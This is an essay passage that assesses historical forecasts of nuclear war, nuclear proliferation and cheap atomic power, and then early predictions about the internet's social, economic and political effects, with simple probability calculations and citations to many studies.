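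## Forecasts of nuclear war, nuclear spread and cheap atomic power

The best forecasters of 1945 and 1946 were right about how the great powers would behave over the next few years. Many later forecasters were badly wrong about when nuclear war would come, how many countries would get the bomb and how cheap atomic electricity would be. Prominent people expected bombs to go off by 1970 and as many as twenty countries to have them by 1975. The American government expected the country to have more than seven times as much nuclear power in 2000 as it did.

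### War within ten years

In December 1960 the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow told an audience of American scientists that if the nuclear arms race continued and accelerated, some of the bombs would go off "within, at the most, ten years". He called this a certainty. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (Schelling, 2005), the economist Thomas Schelling recalled that Snow had called thermonuclear war a "mathematical certainty", and said that nobody had seemed to find the forecast extravagant. *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2010), a critical history of nuclear fears by the political scientist John Mueller, gives a slightly weaker version of the forecast, which an accidental explosion would also have fulfilled.

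No bomb went off in war or by accident. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which Snow's defenders could cite, but both superpowers went on adding to their arsenals for years afterwards.

Other experts were almost as sure. The American diplomat Joseph Grew thought in 1945 that a war with the Soviet Union was "as certain as anything in this world". Around 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn doubted that the world would reach 2000, or perhaps even 1965, without a cataclysm, unless people thought harder about strategy. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, believed that nothing could prevent a third world war. A scientist said in 1974 that the world would have to expect a deadly nuclear explosion every four or five years, which would have meant at least ten by now.

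Mueller chose these examples to show that nuclear fear was excessive, so they do not represent everyone. Winston Churchill told Parliament in 1955 that a major war was "most unlikely" for three or four years, because until then only the United States could deliver a full-scale hydrogen bomb attack at a few hours' notice (*Living with the Bomb*, a New Zealand article of the time, discusses the speech). In 1983 the American scholar Michael Mandelbaum predicted that nuclear weapons would remain and the superpowers would keep deterring each other, according to *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a Brookings Institution history of nuclear forecasts. Both men were right, though Churchill's forecast was easier because it covered only a few years.

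Expectations of war also followed the political mood more closely than the number of weapons. Mueller reports that an index of American magazines listed over 400 articles a year on nuclear topics from 1961 to 1963, about 120 in 1967 and 665 in 1983. The number of articles fell between 1963 and 1967 even though the arsenals did not shrink. Snow may partly have been repeating what the frightened people around him already believed.

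### What eighty quiet years can show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the chance of use is *p* in every year, and one year does not affect the next, the chance of eighty years without use is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰.

| Yearly risk of use | Chance of eighty quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 3% | 9% |

The absence of nuclear use since 1945 is about ten times as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as at 3 per cent, so it is strong evidence against the higher figure. But it is only about twice as likely at 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent. Someone who started by thinking all three risks equally likely should now give probabilities of about 63 per cent to the 0.1 per cent risk, 31 per cent to the 1 per cent risk and 6 per cent to the 3 per cent risk. Together, these still imply a 27 per cent chance of nuclear use in the next eighty years.

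Snow's forecast did worse. If by "certainty" he meant a 99 per cent chance of an explosion within ten years, there was only a 1 per cent chance that the 1960s would pass without one. A forecast of a 50 per cent chance per decade would have fitted the 1960s reasonably well, but it would have implied only a 1 in 256 chance of eight decades in a row without an explosion.

The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *How Confident Should a Nuclear Optimist Be* argues against complacency on the statistical ground that 64 years without nuclear use cannot justify 95 per cent confidence about more than the next 21. The figure seems to come from calculating the highest yearly risk that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of 64 years without use. That risk is about 4.6 per cent, or one use every 21 or 22 years on average. For eighty years without use, it is about 3.7 per cent, or one every 27 years. These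 are the highest risks plausible given the record, and the true risk could be far lower.

The risk varied from year to year. Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If he was right, those two weeks alone cut the world's chance of avoiding war over the whole period by at least a third. The calculation also has a survivorship problem, because anyone alive to do it is bound to find that no war has killed everyone. This matters much less for the use of one or two bombs, which most people would survive.

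Near misses provide some extra evidence. In January 1961, weeks after Snow's speech, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a single safety device kept one of them from exploding. In 1980 a Titan missile exploded in its silo at Damascus, Arkansas. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly indicated that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. The journalist Eric Schlosser, who has investigated such cases, argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023) that the government's figures on close calls are not trustworthy.

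A list like this is hard to draw conclusions from, because nobody knows how likely each incident was to end in a nuclear explosion. If there were ten serious incidents, each with a 10 per cent chance of ending in one, the chance of no explosion was 35 per cent. If the safeguards were better than they looked and the chance was 1 per cent each time, the chance of no explosion was 90 per cent.

### Taboo, lack of targets or luck

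Fear of retaliation, which Brodie relied on, cannot fully explain why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. The United States did not use them in Vietnam, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan or Britain in the Falklands, although their opponents had no nuclear weapons.

Schelling attributes much of the non-use of nuclear weapons to a taboo that grew stronger over time. In 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained of a "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons and wanted to remove the taboo. President Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". But in 1964 President Johnson said that after "19 peril-filled years" any use would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling thinks the nineteen years had become a reason for restraint,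 since each year without their use made using nuclear weapons a bigger break with the past. The line between using none and using one was also easy to see, while a war that has gone nuclear has no obvious place to stop.

His best evidence is that the Soviet Union spent heavily in the 1960s on aircraft that could drop ordinary bombs, even though its official position was that any war in Europe would be nuclear. The aircraft would have been useless in such a war.

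Mueller doubts that the taboo made much practical difference. He thinks commanders probably never had a compelling military reason to use the bomb, mainly because they could not find suitable targets. An American study during the Korean War found that it was "extremely rare" to identify large masses of enemy troops in time, and another during the Vietnam War found little use for nuclear weapons against small groups under forest cover. The lack of targets explains much of why nuclear weapons were not used in those two wars. But Dulles and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly considered using atomic bombs to help the French in Vietnam in 1954 partly because doing so would make such weapons more acceptable, so they evidently felt a restraint unrelated to targets.

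Schelling leaves room for luck, since he says we do not know whether the tradition of non-use could have recovered if Truman had used the bomb in Korea. A taboo mainly restrains leaders who are deciding whether to attack, and does little about a faulty switch or a false alarm. Luck or good engineering must therefore explain some of the escapes, even if Schelling is right about why leaders did not use nuclear weapons in wars. If he is right, the yearly risk of deliberate use probably fell as the tradition aged, but a single use could quickly raise it.

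### Twenty-five nuclear states

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975, "unless we are successful". He added that a president in the 1970s might have to face as many as twenty-five. Four countries had the bomb at the time, and nine have it today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

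Other forecasts that Mueller and Yusuf collected were also much too high. The actual numbers below include Israel from about 1967, although it has never confirmed having nuclear weapons, and India from its first test in 1974.

| Forecaster | Date | Nuclear states forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| American intelligence | 1958 | Perhaps 16 by 1968 | 6 |
| Kennedy, as a candidate | 1960 | 10, 15 or 20 by 1964 | 5 |
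| Kennedy, as president | 1963 | 15 or 20 by 1975, without successful action | 7 |
| Leonard Beaton, British scholar | 1966 | Up to 32 by 1995 | 8 |

A month before Kennedy's warning, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, sent him a memorandum naming eight countries that might get the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. McNamara expected the cost of making nuclear weapons to fall by a factor of two to five, which might lead many more countries to build them later. Only China and Israel got the bomb within that time. India tested one in 1974, and South Africa built six, which it later dismantled.

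Yusuf found that every country that eventually got the bomb had been on at least one forecaster's list of possible nuclear states. But the lists were long, and most of the countries on them never built a bomb. Forecasts of timing were also poor. In 1957 American analysts thought China would need more than ten years even to begin a weapons programme, but it tested a bomb in 1964. They also overestimated the Soviet missile force. A 1957 estimate allowed for up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when there were four.

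Forecasters' main mistake was to count the countries that could build a bomb instead of the countries that wanted one. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country able to build a bomb had yet resisted the temptation. He was generalizing from three or four cases, and the claim may already have been false, because Beaton and John Maddox judged in 1962 that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957. Forecasters could work out from falling costs which countries would be able to build one, but not which would choose to. Kropotkin had made a similar mistake when he assumed that factories would leave the cities once cheap power allowed them to.

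Many experts predicted that the bomb would spread. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and officials shared a "proliferation paradigm", a common view of the nuclear past and future that limited what they could imagine. If so, their forecasts were not independent of one another, and their agreement, which looked like strong evidence, was worth little more than a single forecast.

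### Did the warning defeat itself?

Kennedy's forecast may have failed because people acted to prevent it from coming true. He had made it conditional on such efforts failing, and McNamara's memorandum compared the spread of weapons with and without a test ban. The partial test ban followed in August 1963. After the Chinese test, a presidential committee warned in 1965 that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and nearly every country without the bomb eventually promised not to get one. In the 1970s the United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up work that could have led to a bomb.

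A good warning can look like a bad forecast. Suppose an adviser in 1963 expects 20 nuclear states by 1975 if governments do nothing and 8 if they act, and thinks a loud warning has a 75 per cent chance of making them act. After the warning, the adviser's average forecast is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 20, or 11 states. If the public remembers only the 20 and the number turns out to be 7, the adviser looks foolish despite having thought a number near 7 quite likely.

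We would also see 7 if 20 had been a bad guess from the start, so we cannot tell from the total whether it was. It is better to look at which countries held back, and when.

In 1962 Beaton and Maddox listed ten countries that could build a bomb by about 1971. Five (Canada, West Germany, Italy, Japan and Australia) were allies under American protection, and none has built one. Of the five without such protection, China, India and Israel built bombs, while Sweden and Switzerland did not. This fits the forecast in a 1960 American intelligence estimate that allies would not build bombs as long as they trusted American guarantees. But ten countries is a small sample, and Britain and France built bombs despite being allies.

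The security guarantees also predated Kennedy's 1963 warning, so they could not have been a response to it. NATO dates from 1949, and the United States signed its security treaties with Australia and Japan in 1951. These guarantees probably kept down the number of nuclear states, and forecasters who gave them too little weight simply made a mistake.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came after Kennedy's 1963 warning, but many countries had shown little interest in the bomb before the treaty existed. Beaton and Maddox described the mood in eight of their ten countries as non-nuclear in 1962. Kennedy's unconditional forecast of 1960 had already failed by the end of 1964. The forecasts were therefore probably much too high from the start, and the treaty and American pressure then reduced the number of nuclear states, perhaps by a handful. Kennedy deserves some credit for making his 1963 warning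 conditional, but not for his numbers.

The worry about nuclear spread may have been reasonable even though few states have nuclear weapons. François Heisbourg argues in *How Bad Would the Further Spread of Nuclear Weapons Be* that the lasting taboo on using them has made past proliferation look more harmless than it was.

### Electricity too cheap to meter

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". People have since argued about whether he meant fission reactors or fusion, which nobody had yet harnessed. The forecast has not come true on either reading, since electricity companies still charge households by the unit.

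More careful estimates had been available for years. In 1946 scientists advised the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that atomic power would cost 23 per cent more than power from coal, as Time reported. They thought a 75,000-kilowatt plant would cost $25 million, or about $333 per kilowatt. If interest and repayment took 10 per cent of that each year and the plant produced 80 per cent of its maximum output, construction alone would add about half a cent to the cost of each kilowatt-hour.

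Economists at the Cowles Commission, a research group in Chicago, made the same point about building costs. Harvard Business Review's *Atomic Power in Selected Industries* (1949), a summary of their work, reported that capital charges were a significant part of the cost, while the uranium or thorium was not. The optimists had focused on the energy in a pound of uranium and paid too little attention to the price of the plant. Power Magazine notes that enthusiasts had promised atomic cars, atomic locomotives and houses heated by small reactors, but none of these existed by 1953.

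The full Cowles study, *Economic Aspects of Atomic Power* (Marschak and Schurr, 1950), examined what atomic power could do for the economy as a whole. It covered individual industries, including aluminium, cement, glass, steel and railways. This was a much better question than whether electricity would be nearly free, because an industry's direct savings from cheap electricity are limited by how much it spends on energy.

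Even if Strauss had been right about the price of electricity, the direct gain to the country would have been small. Americans spent about $5 billion on electricity in 1950, less than 2 per cent of national output. If about half of that paid for generation and the rest for wires and service, even free generation would have saved them less than 1 per cent of national output.

One objection is that this leaves out new uses, since factories gained far more from being rearranged around electric motors than from saving coal. But factories could already run those motors on electricity from coal. Most of the large gains had come from new ways of using electricity, while atomic power offered a new source of it. Tybout (1957), in a paper for a congressional committee, pointed out that American national income grew 3.83 times between 1900 and 1950 while energy use grew 3.48 times. But richer people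 also buy more energy, so the two would rise together even if energy contributed little to growth.

The Atomic Energy Commission made a more specific forecast in 1962, when it projected 734 gigawatts of American nuclear power by 2000. The actual figure was about 98. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, a former director of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, examined this and other failures in *Energy in Retrospect* (Weinberg, 1990). The Commission had assumed that the country would use 135 quads of energy in 2000 (a quad is a quadrillion British thermal units), about a third more than the 99 or so it actually used. It had also assumed that nuclear power would supply about 30 per cent of the total, nearly four times the actual share of about 8 per cent.

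Weinberg says he and many others had treated the ratio of energy use to national output as constant because it held steady from 1945 to 1975, forgetting that it had fallen between 1920 and 1940. It started falling again after the oil embargo of 1973, as prices rose and people used energy more efficiently. Most forecasters in the early 1970s expected the country to use about 115 quads in 1985, but in 1986 it used 74, the same as in 1973.

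Nuclear power's share was small mainly because reactors became far more expensive to build and because many Americans opposed large power plants of any kind. Weinberg noted that the dream of the 1950s was coming true in France, where the state was more centralised. France got about three quarters of its electricity from reactors by 2000, so the American forecast failed for reasons other than technical impossibility.

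Building costs are still the main difficulty in the United States. Subsidies introduced in 2005 led companies to start four reactors. They abandoned two during construction and finished the others in 2023 and 2024, late and far over budget, according to AIER (2026), a free-market research institute. The institute blames both complex technology and government policy.

Weinberg concluded that the energy world of 10, 20 or 50 years ahead "cannot be known", and he advised governments to choose policies that could survive surprises. Yet he made a good forecast in the same essay. He expected owners to keep old power plants running well past their planned lives, because a plant can produce cheap electricity once they have paid off its building costs. American regulators have since allowed most of the country's reactors to run for sixty years.

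## The internet

The ARPANET, the American research network that grew into the internet, linked its first computers in 1969. Few people outside universities and laboratories noticed computer networks until the early 1990s, when the World Wide Web and the first easy-to-use browsers appeared. Specialists therefore had more than twenty years to think about how networks would affect society before nearly everyone else began to.

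At first, specialists did not see computers mainly as a way to connect people. Clark, Field and Richards (2010) trace the early forecasts in *Computer networks and the Internet*. In 1945 the engineer Vannevar Bush imagined a desk that would store and link all of a researcher's documents, but a colleague who wanted to see them would have had to sit at the desk. In 1967 Larry Roberts, who led the ARPANET project, listed messages among its possible uses but judged them "not an important motivation for a network of scientific computers", yet users took up email as soon as they had it.

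### Before the web

J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who had each directed the Pentagon office behind the ARPANET, made the best-known early forecast in *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968). They predicted online communities "not of common location, but of common interest". They reasoned that only a few people can contribute to solving any hard problem, and that those people rarely live near one another. If they meet only occasionally, they may need a year to do a week's communicating.

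They also calculated that in 1968 an hour on such a network would have cost each user about $16, including $5 for processing and $3 for transmission. A day trip by air from Boston to Washington cost about the same per working hour, counting the traveller's time. The price of computing had been falling by at least half every two years, and three halvings would cut the $5 to about 63 cents in six years. The price of transmission was falling much more slowly, and they worried that it would soon be the main expense.

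The forecast of online communities was right about what would happen and how, but its timing was too early. Licklider and Taylor thought working systems might reach a critical size in as little as six years, but most American households did not have internet access until more than thirty years later. They also thought that people online would be happier because they could choose their companions by interest rather than proximity. The evidence for this is weaker. When the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks in 2018, they reported feeling slightly better. But people use Facebook largely to keep up with those they already know, so the experiment is not a very good test of the prediction.

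Licklider and Taylor thought the effect on society would depend on whether being online was "a privilege or a right", and warned that a network open only to a favoured few could widen the gap in intellectual opportunity. Access remained a privilege for decades. About six billion people were online by 2025, but more than two billion were not. Their prediction that unemployment would disappear forever, because everyone would be busy debugging software, was probably a joke.

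In 2001, Paul Baran, an engineer who had designed a network to survive a nuclear attack, recalled describing a "virtual department store" to marketing professionals in 1966. Customers would use a television to choose hardware, then tools, then a drill, and could call up an independent review of it. A recollection 35 years later is weak evidence, but Baran also left written forecasts. His 1971 report for the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank, covered online shopping, news and banking, according to CircleID's *IFTF Tribute to Paul Baran* (2011). Extracts in Boing Boing's *Prophecies of the Internet, 1971* (2011) include forecasts of a newspaper tailored to each reader and films from a video library.

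Baran gave his reasons in a 1969 essay, *On the Impact of the New Communications Media upon Social Values*. Equipment prices were falling fast, so he thought the serious obstacles were institutional, such as copyright law and regulation. Computers could give buyers exact prices and specifications, which would leave less for salesmen to do, and manufacturers might sell directly to the public. He was right about the services, but online sales made up only about 16 per cent of American retail in 2024, and many went through Amazon, a new and very large intermediary. He also repeated a claim, popular among programmers, that the richest man in the world in 2000 would be a programmer, and it turned out to be Bill Gates.

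The economist Herbert Simon made a more general forecast in 1971, much of which is reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). He argued that information uses up its recipients' attention, as rabbits use up lettuce, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He asked his friends to work out the full cost of a newspaper, including the time they spent reading it. If a newspaper costs $3 and takes an hour to read, the full cost to a reader who values an hour at $20 is $23.

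Simon's forecast is almost purely structural, depending only on the falling cost of information and the fixed number of hours in a day. It contradicted the common assumption that more information is always better. It gave no date or size to grade, but it was right about the direction and mechanism. Simon was more hopeful about the remedy, expecting common sense to protect people from the worst effects and organisations to want systems that absorbed more information than they produced. He was thinking of managers, who want to save attention, and did not consider companies that would profit from using up as much of it as possible.

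The longest list of predictions from this period is in *Teletext and Videotex in the United States*, which the Institute for the Future published in 1982. Videotex sent pages of text to a television or a terminal and let the user reply. The institute estimated that 40 per cent of American households would have it by the end of the century, as Kevin Kelly recalls in *The Binding Uncertainty of the Present*, published on The Technium. Videotex failed in the United States, where the newspaper company Knight Ridder closed its service in 1986 after losing about $50 million. But 41.5 per cent of American households had the internet in August 2000. The institute was wrong about the technology but almost exactly right about the size and date of the change, probably with some luck.

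The institute's other predictions had mixed results. The ones below come from extracts in Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today’s digital world*.

| Forecast for about 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Much more work at home | 3.3 per cent of American workers mainly worked at home in 2000 |
| News limited to topics each household likes | Common, but mostly after 2000 |
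| Bank branches matter much less | The number of branches grew until 2009, then fell |
| Regular electronic referendums | Not adopted |
| Perhaps the end of the two-party system | Two parties still hold almost every seat in Congress |

Most of the technical possibilities came about. The political predictions failed because they depended on election rules, which the technology did not change. America's two parties survive largely because each seat goes to whoever gets the most votes, and cheaper communication among voters does little to change that. Kelly grades the whole list "kinda", since most of the predicted things happen somewhere and the institute rarely said how common they would be. He also points out that the institute expected large companies to communicate with households, and so did not foresee households communicating with one another.

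The Harvard historian Jill Lepore found a similar split in *Toward the Year 2018*, a 1968 book of forecasts by scientists and other experts. In *What 2018 Looked Like Fifty Years Ago*, Lepore (2019) concluded that most of the machines they expected now exist, but that most have had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated in 1968". Her finding about the machines fits *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, which reports that about 80 per cent of one set of computing forecasts from the same period came true.

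Her examples only partly support the second half. J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs correctly predicted that pictures, text and control of distant computers would become almost as universal as the telephone, but wrote of the effects, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess". The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool predicted that researchers would be able to combine people's tax, school, hospital and shopping records from one desk. He asked whether researchers would have the legal right to do this, but declined to answer. Both men left the consequences open, so they did not get them wrong, but Carlos DeCarlo of IBM did. He expected American institutions to absorb the new technology "without basic damage" to the country's values.

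In an NPR interview that WSHU (2018) carried, Lepore said that if she repeated the exercise, she would ask humanists, activists and others whom the 1968 book left out. Nobody has tested whether they would forecast better. Pool, whom she rates as the most prescient contributor, was a social scientist, which slightly supports her view.

### A thousand voices from the early 1990s

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* is the largest collection of forecasts about the internet. Janna Anderson and 65 students compiled it in 2003 with money from Elon and Pew. It contains more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. The compilers did not grade the statements because they thought it was too soon. They began their search with 200 well-known internet personalities, and Elon warns that Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media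 Lab, are slightly over-represented. The database is therefore a good record of what prominent people expected, but it cannot be used to calculate how often forecasters were right.

Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, sorted 244 predictions from 1993 to 1995, mostly from the *New York Times* and *Wired*. Internet service providers, online chat and spam were the subject of only one prediction each. Book and Frontani declined to grade the predictions because most were too vague to measure, yet they concluded that the successes "far outweigh what is absent". That comparison means little, because nobody can count everything that forecasters failed to mention.

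Contributors to the database can look brilliant or silly, depending on which predictions a reader picks. An Elon University list of accurate predictions includes one that there would be an online bookstore within two or three years. The New Statesman (2016) instead chose one from Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, who hoped his daughter would one day find a rolled-up colour screen in her cereal packet.

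Some entries are specific enough to grade. Several forecasters expected buyers and sellers to deal with each other directly, and one entry in Elon's database suggested that travel agencies, property listings and stockbrokers might disappear. The number of American travel agents has roughly halved since 2000, while estate agents are still numerous. Estate agents were harder to replace because a house, unlike a flight, is not a standard product that a computer can describe completely, and because industry rules and listing systems protected them. In Book and Frontani's sample, only the technology analyst Esther Dyson predicted that people would prefer to use intermediaries online.

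### Could governments control it?

In February 1996 John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist and co-founder of a digital rights group, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. He was angry about a new American law against indecent material online. He told governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather" and no means of enforcement that internet users had reason to fear. He argued that the network had no borders and its users had no bodies there for a government to coerce. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, had suggested something similar when he said that people in China and Iraq were talking to Americans without their governments knowing.

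The law professor Lawrence Lessig predicted in his 1999 book *Code* that governments would be able to regulate the internet. He argued that the early network was free because its software did not identify users or check where they were. Businesses would want this information in order to sell things, and would change the software to collect it. Governments could then regulate the businesses, which were few, had offices and could be fined.

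Lessig correctly predicted both that the internet would become easier to control and how this would happen. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo had said this was impossible, but experts told the court that Yahoo could locate about 70 per cent of French users from their network addresses. In the same year President Clinton compared China's attempt to control the internet to nailing jelly to a wall. China now has more than a billion internet users and blocks most of them from Google and Facebook. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024.

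Barlow's mistake was to think only about information. Signals travel through cables and companies in particular countries, and users have bodies, so police can arrest them. He was partly right, since determined people can often get around controls and censorship is rarely complete. The American law that provoked him did lose most of its force in 1997, but that was because the Supreme Court struck down its main provisions.

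In 2011, experts were still divided over whether technology firms would protect users from government interference by 2020. *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020), which reviews forecasts from several Pew and Elon surveys, reports that 51 per cent of those who answered thought the firms would. One of the doubters, the consultant Stowe Boyd, said in 2020 that the internet had become a "patchwork quilt of government-constrained internets".

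Language also kept the network divided, though DeCarlo had expected in 1968 that the world would adopt an expanded form of English. In 2011 most of the experts surveyed rejected the idea that English would displace other languages online, and their forecast held up well. David Clark, one of the internet's early engineers, was among them. He later explained that it is easier for a thousand entrepreneurs to translate a web page into Chinese than for a billion Chinese people to learn English.

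### The death of distance

Baran predicted in 1969 that communication would largely replace transport, and that big cities could become as uneconomic as the small farm. The journalist Frances Cairncross popularised a milder version of this forecast in her 1997 book *The Death of Distance*. She expected distance to stop affecting the cost of communicating, so that firms could locate any work done on a screen wherever they liked. She thought cities would survive, but more as centres of entertainment and culture than of office work.

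The economists Jess Gaspar and Edward Glaeser disagreed in a 1996 paper. They accepted that a phone call or an email can replace a meeting, but argued that cheaper communication also lets people keep up more relationships, many of which lead to meetings. Someone who met each of 10 business contacts six times a year had 60 meetings. If email raises the number of contacts to 25 and cuts the meetings with each to three, the total rises to 75. This is another case of rebound, and it implies that people may want to live in cities more when communication gets cheaper. Gaspar and Glaeser noted that business travel had grown along with telecommunications.

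For more than twenty years their forecast looked better than Baran's. Cairncross was right about the price of communicating, since a video call to another continent now costs almost nothing extra. But New York City grew from 7.3 million people in 1990 to 8.8 million in 2020, and London grew by about two million. Firms sent call centres and programming work abroad, while well-paid industries such as finance and software stayed in a few expensive places.

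Then the pandemic forced office workers to stay at home. Americans worked about 7 per cent of paid days from home in 2019, more than 60 per cent in the spring of 2020 and still roughly a quarter several years later. The main obstacle to remote work had been social rather than technical, since fast connections and video calls had been available for a decade. An employee gains little from working at home if colleagues hold their meetings in the office, and few firms wanted to switch alone.

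Even so, Arjun Ramani and Nicholas Bloom found that Americans who left the centres of large cities mostly moved to the suburbs of the same cities, because many still had to commute two or three days a week. Wells's rule of an hour's travel each way helps explain this. Someone willing to travel ten hours a week can live an hour from work if they commute five days, but two and a half hours away if they commute only two. Cairncross therefore deserves partial credit for her forecast about offices, though it came true late and only because of a pandemic. Baran's forecast that cities would lose their purpose has failed so far.

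### Wider debate or cyberbalkans?

Many forecasters of the 1990s hoped that the internet would improve public debate. One of those in Book and Frontani's collection, Daniel Max, expected editors and censors to disappear, so that "anyone can publish; anyone can read what is published". He was right about this direct effect, which was supposed to lead in turn to a better informed and more democratic society.

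Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson, two economists then at MIT, questioned this in 1996 and called the alternative "cyberbalkans", after the European region that broke up into hostile states. Their model assumes that people have limited time and attention, and preferences about whom they deal with. When communication is difficult, people mostly deal with their neighbours, whose interests vary. Easy communication and good search let them choose from everyone connected, so their choices depend more on preference and less on geography.

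Suppose a person can keep up with 20 others, and one person in a hundred shares her main interest. In a town of 1,000, only about ten people share it, so at least half of her contacts must have other interests. On a network of a million, about 10,000 people share it, and she can choose all 20 contacts from among them. Her contacts would then be spread over a wider area but have less varied interests. If she prefers variety, though, the same network lets her find 20 people who differ more from one another than any 20 in the town. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson therefore showed when groups would narrow, without predicting that they must, and argued that nobody should take a global village for granted.

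Baran had raised much the same worry about television in 1969, when he asked what would happen if each group had enough channels to keep it "wholly occupied". Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson added the role of search and a way to measure the result.

They were particularly interested in scientists, who went online early. Tanya Rosenblat and Markus Mobius (2004) found signs of the predicted pattern among economists, who had more co-authors at a distance but tended to choose them from the same field. In 2008 the sociologist James Evans examined 34 million articles and found that as journals went online, scientists cited fewer and newer papers. He thought that searching led them straight to the prevailing opinion, whereas leafing through printed journals had made them notice other work. Vincent Larivière and colleagues disputed this in 2009, reporting that citations had been spreading over more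 papers for decades.

Researchers have done much more work on politics. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2011) measured how separately American conservatives and liberals got their news. They took the average conservative share of the audience at outlets conservatives use and subtracted the average share at outlets liberals use. The resulting index is 0 if both groups use the same outlets equally and 100 if they never overlap. It was 7.5 for online news, 10.4 for national newspapers and nearly 19 for people's neighbourhoods. Most people read a few large sites with mixed audiences. In 2017, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Levi Boxell found that polarisation had grown most among Americans over 65, who used the internet least.

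Social media fit the model better. Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues (2023) studied the political news that 208 million American Facebook users could see during the 2020 election. They found much more separation than the earlier studies of web browsing had, and a large set of news sources had an almost entirely conservative audience. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, working on the same project, found that the median user got about half of their content from like-minded people and pages, and about 15 per cent from those with opposing politics.

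But narrower exposure may not make people more extreme. For three months, Nyhan's team showed more than 23,000 consenting users about a third less like-minded content, and found no measurable change in their political attitudes. In an earlier experiment, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to follow accounts from the other side, and the Republicans among them became more conservative. However, Allcott's volunteers became somewhat less polarised on political issues during their four weeks away from Facebook, though they also knew less about the news.

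More recent experiments suggest that how a site ranks posts can matter, as well as whom its users follow. In 2024 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of about 1,250 users of X for ten days. Those who saw fewer posts hostile to the opposing party felt about two points warmer towards it on a 100-point scale. In a study published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that turning on X's ranked feed moved users' views on some issues to the right, but turning it off did not move them back.

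Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson correctly forecast how easily people would be able to filter information. They were partly right about narrowing, which is clear on Facebook but weak in ordinary web browsing. The evidence that narrowing itself caused political division is thin. They also assumed in their model that people would choose their own filters, but on most large platforms a company now does much of the choosing, usually to keep people on the site rather than to give them what they would pick.

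In the Pew and Elon surveys, 56 per cent of experts in 2007–08 rejected the idea that the internet would greatly increase social tolerance, but 81 per cent in 2009–10 agreed that it would make people more intelligent by 2020. Jamais Cascio, one of the optimists, later told Vogels and colleagues that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion, because he and other futurists had treated it mainly as a way to get information.

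### The sceptics

The most famous underestimate of the internet is an article the astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote for *Newsweek* in 1995. He wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, no CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher and no network would change how government works. He also wrote that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month, because the internet had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople.

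Stoll was partly right, although Quartz calls each of his claims wrong and he himself later called the article a "howler". Schools still employ teachers, as he expected, and his complaint about unreliable information still holds. He was clearly wrong about shopping and about newspapers, whose circulation has fallen by more than half in most rich countries since 2000. His comparison of online shopping with the mall was fair for 1995, but he didn't consider how online shopping might grow. It lacked secure payment, which companies had a strong incentive to supply. Netscape was adding encryption to its browser at about the time he wrote, and Amazon opened that July.

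The sociologist Tom Forester had been equally doubtful in 1992. In an article in Elon University's database, he pointed out that video recorders, home faxes and portable phones had left home life basically the same, and that buyers had ignored one "home of the future" after another. His doubt was reasonable given that record, but he was wrong because none of those devices connected people as the internet did.

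The economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet's growth would soon slow drastically. By 2005 or so, he wrote, it would be clear that its effect on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's. He argued that Metcalfe's law was flawed because most people have nothing to say to each other. The law holds that a network's value grows with the number of possible connections between its users, so a network with ten times as many users is about a hundred times as valuable.

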